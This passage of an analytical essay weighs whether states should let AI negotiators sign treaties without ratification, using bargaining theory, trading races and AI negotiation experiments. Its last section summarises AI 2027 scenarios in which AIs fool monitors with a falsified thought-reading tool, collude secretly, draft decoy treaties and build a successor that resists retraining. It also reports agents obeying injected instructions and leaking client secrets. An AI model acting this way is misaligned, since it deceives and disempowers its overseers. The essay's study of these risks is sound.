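| Karger and colleagues, median forecast | 28 years | 0.2% |
| Karger and colleagues, experts assuming rapid AI progress | 18 years | 0.3% |
| RAND, with AI agents (added to 2% normal growth) | 12 years | 0.5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario in 2030 | 5 years | 1.1% |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, slower case with consumption | 2.2 years | 2.6% |
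| *AI 2040*, average for the 2030s | 16 months | 4.3% |
| *AI 2027*, robot economy without trade | 1 year | 5.5% |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nonstop and all reinvested | 9 months | 7.3% |

These estimates may continue to differ even as AI becomes more capable. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The sceptics point to slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that if AI automates all work, the physical obstacles are too small to keep growth at a few per cent, so anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also reports that the organisation now thinks explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had once thought.

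An economy's doubling time is also only a rough guide to how much any one deal loses through delay. A contract for next winter's fuel may hardly change in value during a month of hearings, while an agreement to share AI software could be out of date before the vote, even in an economy growing at 3 per cent.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how many bad agreements it catches. Suppose a bad agreement would harm State A as much as a good one would benefit it, and that its legislators reject every bad agreement and no good ones. If opportunities double every twenty years, a thirty-day review is worthwhile when more than about one agreement in 350 is bad. That threshold rises to one in 19 if opportunities double every year, and to one in three if they double every thirty days. It would be higher in practice because real legislators would miss some bad agreements. However, a merger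 that nobody can undo might do far more harm than a good one would do good, and this would lower the threshold.

### What it costs to keep a partner waiting

The delay also matters to State B, which will compare the value of State A's deal after the review with the value of the deal State C's AI will sign tonight. If State B can accept only one, it will choose State C's offer when that offer is worth more than State A's offer multiplied by 2^(−*T*/*D*).

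Suppose a deal between States A and B would be worth 100 if it took effect tonight, and they plan to split it equally. With yearly doubling, State B's half is worth 47.2 after a thirty-day legislative review. State B will therefore turn down 46 from State C but accept 49. State A can keep its partner by promising it 51.9 instead of 50, because 51.9 will be worth 49 after the review. The review thus leads State A to concede about two more units, and it also reduces the value of State A's own share.

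If State A could get 20 from another partner, it will stop conceding before its share falls below 20.

| Opportunities double every | State B's 50 after thirty days | Share needed to match 49 from State C | Offer from State C that State A cannot match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 49.9 | 50 is enough | More than 79.7 |
| 1 year | 47.2 | 51.9 | More than 74.5 |
| 30 days | 25 | 98 | More than 30 |

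In the first two rows, State A can keep both its review and its partner against almost any plausible competitor. In the last row, it would have to give up nearly everything to match State C's offer of 49, so it would let State B leave. State A could do much better by shortening the review. If it cut hearings from thirty days to three, State B's half would be worth 46.7, and State A could match State C's offer by promising 52.5.

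State B must also consider that State A's legislature may reject the deal. The month's delay alone lowers the value of the offer by only 2.8 units, to 47.2. If State C finds another partner during that month, and a rejection would leave State B with nothing, a 10 per cent chance of rejection lowers the value by another 4.7 units. A state whose legislature takes a month but nearly always approves can therefore be a more attractive partner than one whose legislature votes in a day but often refuses. An exit fee would make up some of the difference.

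All of this applies to a partner deciding where to do business. But a partner that expects to be weaker by the end of the hearings may have a more dangerous alternative than taking its business elsewhere.

### When waiting could start a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why they might fight anyway. If one state is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it has the power to demand better ones. The other state may attack now, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peace.

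Suppose States A and B are disputing something worth 100, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and a war would cost each of them 10. State B can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. But State A is building up its forces while its legislature debates, and by the thirtieth day State B's chance of winning will have fallen by *f* points. State A could then expect 50 + *f* − 10 from fighting, and it will not settle for less, whatever its AI agreed to a month earlier. That leaves at most 60 − *f* for State B. If *f* is more than 20, this is less than the 40 it can expect from fighting today.

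The threshold of 20 points is the combined loss the two sides avoid by making peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same condition lies behind several apparently different causes of war. Bargaining can break down when power shifts from one round to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize, so victory is worth less. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall has to exceed 25 points.

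The threshold can also be lower, because 20 is correct only if State A, once stronger, still gives State B the best terms it could credibly have promised. If the two split the savings from peace equally, State B gets 50 − *f*, so it prefers to fight today if *f* is more than 10. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes every demand and leaves the other with just enough to accept. Even a small fall could then lead State B to attack, unless State A conceded enough during the hearings to make up for it.

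A shift this large usually takes longer than a thirty-day review. Suppose the two states start equal, State A's forces keep doubling, and State B's do not grow. The result depends on whether the odds of victory are proportional to the ratio of the two sides' strengths or to the square of that ratio.

| State A's forces double every | Fall in State B's chance in thirty days, if odds follow strength | If odds follow the square of strength |
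|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Less than 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 1 year | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 30 days | 16.7 points | 30 points |

With yearly doubling, the hearings would have to last about fifteen months to lower State B's chance by 20 percentage points, or about seven months if the odds follow the squares. Both figures assume that State B makes no progress during the hearings.

The balance of power could also shift suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If State A's engineers expected to build superintelligence in the third week of the hearings, and this would cut State B's chance of winning a war from 50 per cent to almost nothing, State B would have a strong reason to attack in the first week.

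Past cases suggest some caution about how often fear of decline leads to war. Fearon doubts that it was enough by itself in 1914, the case he examines most closely, though he quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders took greater risks because the growth of Russian power alarmed them, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The growth they feared was also spread over years, so a month's review would be dangerous only if AI shifted power much faster than industry and railways did.

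### What a freeze can do

Signing faster does not by itself solve Fearon's problem. If both AIs had full authority and signed overnight, State A could still break the treaty once it was strong enough, just as it could reject an unsigned one. State B is safer only if something stops the shift in power.

Interim terms can do this. If State A stops adding launchers during the hearings, State B's chance of winning stays near 50 per cent, so it has little reason to attack. State A may want the freeze too. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength, because it may avoid being attacked. He compares this with the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that had won territory let its rivals make gains of their own.

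A partial freeze can be enough. If State B's chance would otherwise fall by 30 points, a freeze that prevents half of the shift reduces the fall to 15. This is below the threshold of 20, but above the threshold of 10 that applies if the states would split the savings from peace equally.

But the freeze must cover whatever is shifting the balance between the two states. A ban on new launchers won't reassure State B if State A's advantage comes from software that improves every week. A promise not to change the agreed text won't reassure State B either, because State A's legislators can still reject the text on the thirtieth day and send their AI back to ask for more.

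Interim terms can also make matters worse if they transfer something that changes the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. For States A and B, the equivalent might be a data centre, or enough information about an AI system to attack it. A cautious agreement would delay such transfers until after both votes.

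A freeze on building up forces does little to prevent surprise attack. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first, rather than waiting to be attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, because one side will always be tempted to move first. With costs of 10 each, the threshold is again 20 points. That danger exists before the talks and after the treaty takes effect, so it is a poor reason to skip the hearings in between.

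### A market where microseconds decide

In some markets, who profits already depends almost entirely on speed, because everyone can see the news and knows what to do. A trader on a stock exchange may offer to sell a share at £10. If news then makes the share worth £10.01, other traders race to buy at the old price before the seller can cancel.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records show only successful orders, so earlier researchers could not see who had lost. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of the exchange's complete message traffic from 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. The winner most often beat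 the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second.

The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading in those shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and a human approving each trade would be too slow to win any.

This speed brings little benefit to anyone but the winner. The share is worth £10.01 whoever gets it, and firms spend heavily on microwave links and specialised hardware to capture the price difference a few microseconds sooner. Traders who post offers must allow for the risk of losing these races, so they charge everyone else a little more. As in the delegation game, each firm has a reason to be faster even though their efforts largely cancel out.

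Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame the arms race on exchange rules that process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. They propose collecting orders and holding an auction at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second, in which everyone trades at the same price. If ten firms want the mispriced share, the one that bids most gets it, and most of the gain goes to the seller. Being ten microseconds faster would help only if the news broke in the last ten microseconds of an interval, or about one time in 10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs of this kind would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

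In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that continuous markets treat computers as if they were infinitely fast, and that processing orders in batches allows for their real limits. States could do the same for treaties, at intervals long enough for legislators. They might agree, for instance, that treaties on AI or border forces take effect only on the first day of each quarter. State B would then compare the offers from States A and C side by side, and State C would gain nothing by being ready to sign overnight. However, State C could refuse to take part.

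A large agreement between states differs from these trades in ways that mostly favour human review. Someone selling shares doesn't care who buys them, because one share in a company is the same as another, but State B cares who signs its missile treaty, because only State A has missiles on the other side of the border. The second trader to reach a mispriced share also gets nothing, whereas a treaty that takes effect a month late usually keeps most of its value. States come closest to the traders' position when they compete for something only one of them can have, such as State C's minerals, because a slow bidder can then lose everything at any rate of growth.

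Trading firms can also recover from bad trades. In about a fifth of the races that Aquilina and colleagues measured, the winner had lost money one second later, which hardly matters to a firm that wins hundreds of races a day. Companies whose AIs sign thousands of small supply contracts are in a similar position. But two states that merge their AI systems do it once, so they have no later deals to make up for a bad merger.

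## What experiments and early markets show about AI delegates

A state that skips ratification to save a month relies entirely on its AI's judgement. How much it risks (the *e* of the delegation game) depends on how well the AI bargains and how closely it follows its principal's wishes. Researchers have begun to measure both by having AI systems negotiate over coloured chips, second-hand bicycles and supply contracts, usually without anyone approving the result.

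### What people gain by giving up the veto

*Choose Your Agent*, in which Zhu and colleagues offered players an Advisor, a Coach or a Delegate, comes closest to measuring how much people lose by keeping a veto over an AI negotiator. Three players hold coloured chips, and each is given different private values for the colours. On each turn one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accept or decline. The game ends after nine turns, and the players keep whatever value they have gained. Because the researchers set the values, they could calculate the largest total gain possible from trading and score each group as a percentage of it.

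The 243 players formed 81 groups. Each group played once with each kind of help, in random order, and any player could ignore the AI on any turn. All three kinds used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues took their comparison without AI from an earlier study of the same game, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), in which 72 groups of people captured 53.7 per cent of the possible gain. People missed the rest because they favoured cautious, even-looking trades, such as one chip for one. In simulations, all-AI groups captured 59.5 per cent.

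| Help on offer | Change in the group's score | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

With the Delegate available, groups captured about 62 per cent of the possible gain, 16 per cent more than people playing without AI. The evidence is only moderate. If the Delegate made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The players without AI also came from a different experiment, so they may have differed in other ways.

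Zhu and colleagues blame the Advisor's poor result on a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it, and for 45 per cent of proposals they didn't ask at all. But the trade figures only partly support this explanation. Accepted proposals from the Advisor were about as numerous as the Delegate's and created nearly as much value (3.20 against 3.29 per trade). Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without AI, which created 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's bolder offers improved the trades open to everyone. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the model took more than ten seconds of each sixty-second turn, which left players less time to read its advice.

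The other parties did not seem to suffer. In games where the Delegate was available, players who never used it to make a proposal gained about 22 per cent more than players in the human-only games, and slightly more than the players who did use it. That result is not statistically significant after correction, and these players had chosen to do without the AI, so some may have been better bargainers. Nobody knew which offers came from an AI, and people might have been more suspicious if they had known.

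Ratification should be less of a disadvantage than the Advisor's veto, because State A's legislators would vote only on the finished treaty and could not shrink each offer along the way.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", under which the AI's trade goes through unless its user cancels it within a set time. This would suit chips or fuel contracts better than mergers, and users who felt obliged to check every trade would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

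Players preferred the Advisor to the Delegate by more than two to one, and one explained, "I also like that I still have full control." If voters feel the same about treaties, governments may find it harder to drop ratification than the delegation game assumes.

### When one side has the better negotiator

When two sides haggle only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, unlike in the chip game, where a good negotiator can make everyone richer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI buyers and sellers negotiate prices for 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Nine language models played both roles against one another, with five buyer budgets and up to thirty rounds of bargaining. Sellers received the wholesale cost, while buyers received only the list price and their own budget.

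One experiment measured the cost of a weak negotiator by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, represented both sides. Sellers with a weaker model got prices 7 to 14 per cent lower than in the baseline, and buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 per cent more. The effect on profit can be much larger. If a seller's costs are 80 per cent of the usual price, a 14 per cent lower price cuts its profit by 70 per cent.

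Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people would notice such losses and switch to a better model, using 69 of the AI company's own employees. In December 2025, each employee talked to the company's AI, Claude, for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. An AI agent then traded for each employee with a budget of $100 and could not consult them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

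Anthropic had secretly run the market four times. In two of the runs, including the one whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

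The employees did not notice the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They were better placed to notice than most principals would be, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets.

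However, a more capable model does not always get the larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a supplier bargained over how many units to order and what to pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer took on average 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model was therefore a poor choice for a seller, and it kept only 27 per cent when it sold to its rivals' best models. Before an important negotiation, a principal would want to test its AI in the role it will play and against the opponent it will face.

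The strongest influence on the split was how patient each AI was instructed to be. The researchers gave both sides two numbers, the fractions of a deal's value that buyer and seller would each keep after one more round. These numbers explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. The more patient side also gets more in the model that König and Slapin applied to European treaties. But a human principal's patience depends on how much they would actually lose by waiting, whereas an AI can bargain as patiently as it is instructed to. State A might be in a hurry and still instruct its AI to bargain as if it had plenty of time.

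That tactic would probably work less well against a real rival. The models in the experiment had no reason to doubt the numbers they received, but State B would have good reason to doubt what State A said about its own patience. Telling an AI to be tough made little difference in Project Deal, where agents traded on behalf of colleagues. Agents with aggressive instructions did not sell more often or buy at lower prices. They got higher prices as sellers, but almost entirely because their owners had asked for more in the first place.

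### Mistakes that cost the principal money

An AI with full authority can also sign something its principal would never have accepted. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyer agents had a simple mandate to stay within a budget, and they sometimes broke it. A small Qwen model overspent most often, 11.8 per cent of the time, while the stronger models did so less than 3 per cent of the time. Seller agents sometimes accepted less than the goods had cost them, at rates from 0.3 to 7.9 per cent.

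A generous budget also made the agents worse bargainers. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the budget that produced the worst discounts than at the one that produced the best. Part of this gap may exist because a buyer who cannot afford the list price must get a discount or go without. But some agents with budgets above the list price paid more than the list price, often after the seller had asked what they could spend and they had answered. These results fit Schelling's argument that a tight limit strengthens a negotiator, provided that the negotiator will stop at it.

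Loss-making deals become much rarer as models improve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, one side accepted a contract that lost it money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between previous-generation models, 0.6 per cent of those between middle-ranking newer models, and none of those between the best newer models. Software that calculates the profit before the AI signs could catch most of the remaining loss-making deals without noticeable delay.

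In the same experiment, the models captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. Under the patience settings, each extra round destroyed between 10 and 60 per cent of a deal's value to one side or the other, and the delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain. These rates are a stress test, because a round between two AIs lasts only seconds. Even if opportunities doubled every thirty days, three ten-second rounds would lose less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. The best models also took slightly longer than the weakest and reached better contracts (98.9 per cent of the possible gain, against 91.0), so there is little reason to hurry the AIs.

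Losses can be much worse when the other side sets out to trick the AI. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked another AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A rival firm or state would have more reason and more patience to trick an AI than these people, who were mostly amusing themselves.

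### Agreements that fail the principal

A deal can stay within the principal's limits and still be much worse than it should have been. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test based on the duties that agency law imposes on people who act for others. An AI negotiates for a simulated customer in cases such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales. Its instructions set two thresholds. For example, it might be free to accept $200 or more, need ratification for offers between $150 and $200, and have to refuse anything lower.

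Liu counts an episode as a "faithful success" only if the AI reaches the right outcome without going below the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. In one scenario in ten, no acceptable deal is possible and the right outcome is to walk away. Seventeen open-weight models (trained models published for anyone to run) each faced 1,435 scenarios. Their success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a simple program that followed careful rules. The models that reached the most deals also tended to be the most faithful, but 48 per cent of all their agreements broke at least one duty.

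Almost every model revealed the customer's limit more often than it accepted a deal that violated it. In one episode, an AI claiming compensation from an internet provider said that its client would settle for $165, then added that she would complain to the regulator unless she got at least $145. The provider gave her $145. Liu's simulated opponent exploits every such slip, which makes it harsher than most current AI negotiators. Among negotiations with this opponent that still ended in agreement, a single sentence revealing the limit reduced two of the models' results by about 30 per cent of the distance between the worst acceptable deal and the best one available.

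This failure is a problem for defenders of ratification because approval at the end would not catch it. A customer asked to approve $145 would probably say yes because the offer is within her limit, without knowing that her AI had ruled out anything better. State A's legislators would be in the same position if their AI had let slip that they would accept 20 units out of 100. To find out, they would have to read the exchanges that led to the treaty, and two AIs can produce several thousand drafts in a night.

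When Liu tested one model with a program that blocked unauthorised signatures, the program removed nearly all the agreements made without permission. It did not prevent leaks, because it did not read the messages. In 30 per cent of the situations, the customer tightened her limit partway through, and 13 per cent of the agreements reached after that met her old limit but not the new one. The models also obeyed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5 to 57 per cent of the cases where they encountered them. One model gave away its client's passport number to satisfy a fake compliance check.

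Unlike Liu's models, which had the customer's preferences, the agents in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had to learn them. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and had an agent trade the book for one they would enjoy. As a check, they also ranked ten books themselves. When comparing any two of those books, the agent picked the one its employee had ranked higher 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented.

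| Study | Failure | Least reliable | Most reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Buyer exceeds its budget | 11.8% | 0.4% |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Seller accepts less than its cost | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | A party accepts a loss | 19.2% | 0% |
| Liu | Agreement breaks at least one duty | 96% | 18% |

Each row compares single models except the third, which compares groups of models. The best models almost never make the failures that simple arithmetic could detect. But the best model in Liu's test still broke a duty in 18 per cent of agreements, though Liu tested no leading commercial models, which might do better.

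### The advantage of answering first

The pressure to delegate depends on fast parties winning deals that slow ones lose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a large advantage for speed in a market simulated at Microsoft. AI assistants shopped for imaginary customers who wanted particular dishes or building services, and AI agents for imaginary restaurants and contractors answered the assistants' questions and sent them offers.

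Given three equally good offers, the assistants took the first 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never, compared with about a third of the time for each if they had ignored the order of arrival. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, it was 4.5-fold (60 per cent against 13.3). In certain tests, some models never waited for a second offer. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the assistants accepted the first offer that seemed good enough, and warn that businesses might start to compete on speed instead of price and quality.

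However, the experiment measured how quickly a business made an offer, which has little to do with how quickly it could bind itself. A restaurant whose AI replied within a second, subject to a manager's approval within the hour, would still have made the first offer. Similarly, State A's AI can make an offer overnight on condition that the legislature ratifies it. State A would be slower to make an offer only if its AI had to wait for the legislature first. The simulated businesses made no conditional offers, so it remains unclear whether an assistant would reject a conditional offer for a firm one that arrived a moment later.

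Speed was also rewarded because the customers' assistants chose too soon. Unlike a mispriced share on the London Stock Exchange, the better restaurant was still available a minute later, so the customer lost by not waiting. Customers could correct this by having their assistants collect offers for a minute before choosing, a small version of the auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed for stock exchanges. Customers would have a reason to make this change, but the simulated assistants had no chance to learn from earlier purchases.

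The same study casts some doubt on the idea that AIs gain by dealing with many partners at once. When a search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers did 4 per cent worse with GPT-4o, 44 per cent worse with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65 per cent worse with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. With three well-matched businesses to choose from, the best models came close to the ideal result. A slow state that is clearly the right partner might therefore be less likely to lose out to many fast ones than the theory suggests, as long as the other side's AI looks for it.

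### AI negotiators in business

Companies already use AI to negotiate small contracts. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Walmart has used Pactum's software to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over its "tail spend", the many minor purchases that a large firm makes. Boeing, BP and other large buyers use systems from Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit. In China, Alibaba's Accio negotiates prices with suppliers, and FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on a second-hand marketplace.

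Commercial systems usually have controls that the experiments left out on purpose. These include rules about which contracts need approval, databases for checking costs, procedures for passing difficult cases to a person, and points at which a human must sign. The AI works within a mandate, and people ratify what falls outside it.

Starting with small purchases made sense for companies. Suppose a review costs $20 of a manager's time and 1 per cent of contracts contain an error worth $500. Reviewing every contract would save at most $5 on each, so the company is better off letting the AI sign. If a bad contract would cost $1 million, the same review would cover its cost even if only one contract in 50,000 were bad. A company also loses little by waiting a day for a manager to approve a deal with a minor supplier, so speed may matter less here than saving the manager's time.

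Payment companies have worked on the related problem of how a seller can tell what a buyer's AI has permission to do. Google developed its Agent Payment Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Bansal and colleagues describe the protocol as using cryptographically signed "Mandates" to handle payments that an AI starts. The signature lets others check that an authorisation is genuine and unaltered. For States A and B, a similar record could settle whether an AI had exceeded its authority, but not whether it had used that authority well.

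Some of the researchers who run these experiments would keep human approval outside them. Anthropic notes that Project Deal's lack of human sign-off does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. Bansal and colleagues say their results favour AI that assists human decision-makers, particularly when the stakes are high. Massachusetts and UNCITRAL already have rules for contracts that software makes, so Anthropic overstates the gap when it writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Those rules determine whether such a contract binds the principal, but not how good the AI has to be.

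### What might carry over to states

AI negotiators working for states probably won't make the crudest of these mistakes. The best models in these experiments had already stopped accepting contracts that lost money, and developers have released much stronger models since. A state would use the best AI it could get, check its arithmetic with separate software, and prepare for months instead of ten minutes. How often a small model from 2024 overspends on a car is therefore a poor guide to how a superintelligent system would handle a missile treaty.

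Ignorance of the principal's wishes is likely to last longer. The agents in Project Swap traded well but still fell short because nobody had told them enough about what their principals wanted. A more capable AI could ask better questions, but somebody would have to answer them, and a state often has no settled answer. If legislators are split between inspections and satellites, the AI cannot discover the state's preference, because the legislature has yet to form one. Some of the time that ratification takes would then move to the start of the talks.

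Differences in bargaining strength could persist however good AI becomes, because outcomes depend on how the two sides' AIs compare. If State B's AI is a year ahead of State A's, State A may do badly even with an excellent negotiator, and it may have no way to find out. Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage only because the same goods sold several times, to comparable buyers, in parallel markets. States A and B would negotiate one border treaty or one merger, and State A's legislators would have no other version to compare it with. If they rated it as fair, that rating might be as unreliable as the employees' ratings were.

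More capable opponents would also make some results worse. Liu's simulated opponent seems harsh today because current AI negotiators often fail to use what they learn about the other side's limit. A superintelligent opponent would use that information, and might work out State A's limit from the pattern of its offers without being told. Project Deal took place among colleagues who would see each other at work the next day, so their general satisfaction is weak evidence of how an AI would fare against a hostile government.

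Experiments with many small deals also make a given error rate look safer than it would be for a state. A firm that gains $100 on each of 990 contracts and loses $2,000 on each of ten bad ones still makes $79,000. A state that merges its AI only once can't offset a bad result with gains from other mergers.

The experiments barely address the danger that an AI negotiator might have aims that conflict with those of the party it represents. Bansal and colleagues point out that customers in their market lost money because their assistants made mistakes, not because the assistants' interests conflicted with theirs, so improving the models reduces the losses. But if a superintelligent negotiator had aims of its own, greater skill would also help it pursue them. In a merger of States A and B, it could trade away some of State A's share of the joint successor for terms that suited itself, in an agreement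 that met every limit in its mandate. None of these studies measures how likely that is.

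## Whether human approval still checks anything

State A's legislators would have thirty days to notice if their negotiator had agreed to a merger that served its own aims instead of theirs. If they couldn't tell such an agreement from a good one, a month of hearings wouldn't protect anyone.

In both the "race" and "slowdown" endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments approve a treaty that superintelligent AIs have drafted.

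### The treaties in *AI 2027*

In the race ending, the leading American AI company hands more and more decisions to an AI called Agent-5, which secretly serves its predecessor, Agent-4, instead of the company. The company monitors Agent-5, but some of the monitors are older AIs that Agent-5 easily outclasses, and another is Agent-4. Agent-5 has also built a tool for reading AIs' thoughts that works in every test case but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. By 2028 the authorities accept almost all of Agent-5's recommendations.

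China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, has hidden aims too, and it secretly agrees with Agent-5 to help each other against the humans. Each persuades its own government to build new weapons. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace in which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments believe that Consensus-1 will want America and China to flourish, and they approve. They don't know that they are ratifying a value handshake, in which Consensus-1 combines the aims of the two AIs. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces every chip that ran Agent-5, and China does much the same. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

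In the slowdown ending, the American company exposes Agent-4, shuts it down and eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligent AI that is honest with its makers. China still relies on DeepCent-2. During talks in July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources.

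The AIs do not trust each other, so they design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce their bargain. They also write a decoy treaty for the public, which gives both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 will openly enforce the decoy and secretly enforce the real bargain, and it will keep doing both despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. If humans approve the treaty, they will lose the power to correct Consensus-1 once it runs on enough chips.

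Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the decoy. Both governments agree and begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. This takes several months, and both sides move at the same pace so that neither can gain by backing out. Around 2030, protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup then removes the government from power.

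AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story so that the United States has several leading AI companies and Agent-4 escapes. More than a dozen countries start using Agent-4, and it forms an alliance with the Chinese AI, here called Deep-2. The two put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, an American AI that is honest with its makers. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. The weaker side gets three-quarters because Elara-3, like the people it represents, would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything in a war.

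Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and officials decide there is no alternative to the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about a public treaty on AI arms control. A third version of Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements, but making enough chips for it takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments keep the truce by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

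| Story | Government | What its own AI tells it | What it doesn't know when it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | United States and China | Consensus-1 will serve both countries | Consensus-1 will serve the two AIs |
| Slowdown ending | United States | The whole bargain | Nothing important |
| Slowdown ending | China | The decoy treaty | Its AI has betrayed it |
| 2026 variant | United States | The whole bargain | Nothing important |
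| 2026 variant | China and the countries using Agent-4 | The arms control treaty | The AIs have divided up space |

Every government in the table ratifies its agreements. In the last two stories, the United States differs from China in having an honest AI. Ratification let China's leaders decide, but DeepCent-2 controlled what they knew about the decision.

Honesty does not guarantee a good result, though. In the 2026 variant, the White House knowingly gives up three-quarters of space because it fears a war. Only the highest levels of the American government know about the bargain, so Congress and voters are as badly informed as the Chinese government. In the slowdown ending, when an opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AIs, the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow.

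An informed government may also profit from its rival's ignorance. The White House gains from DeepCent-2's betrayal of China, so it has little reason to insist that China's leaders understand what they are signing. A state that writes ratification into a treaty cannot count on its rival to make sure it reviews the terms well.

The need for human approval still limits the AIs a little, because they have to make the decoy attractive to both governments. A DeepCent-2 with full authority could have signed away China's interests without offering China anything.

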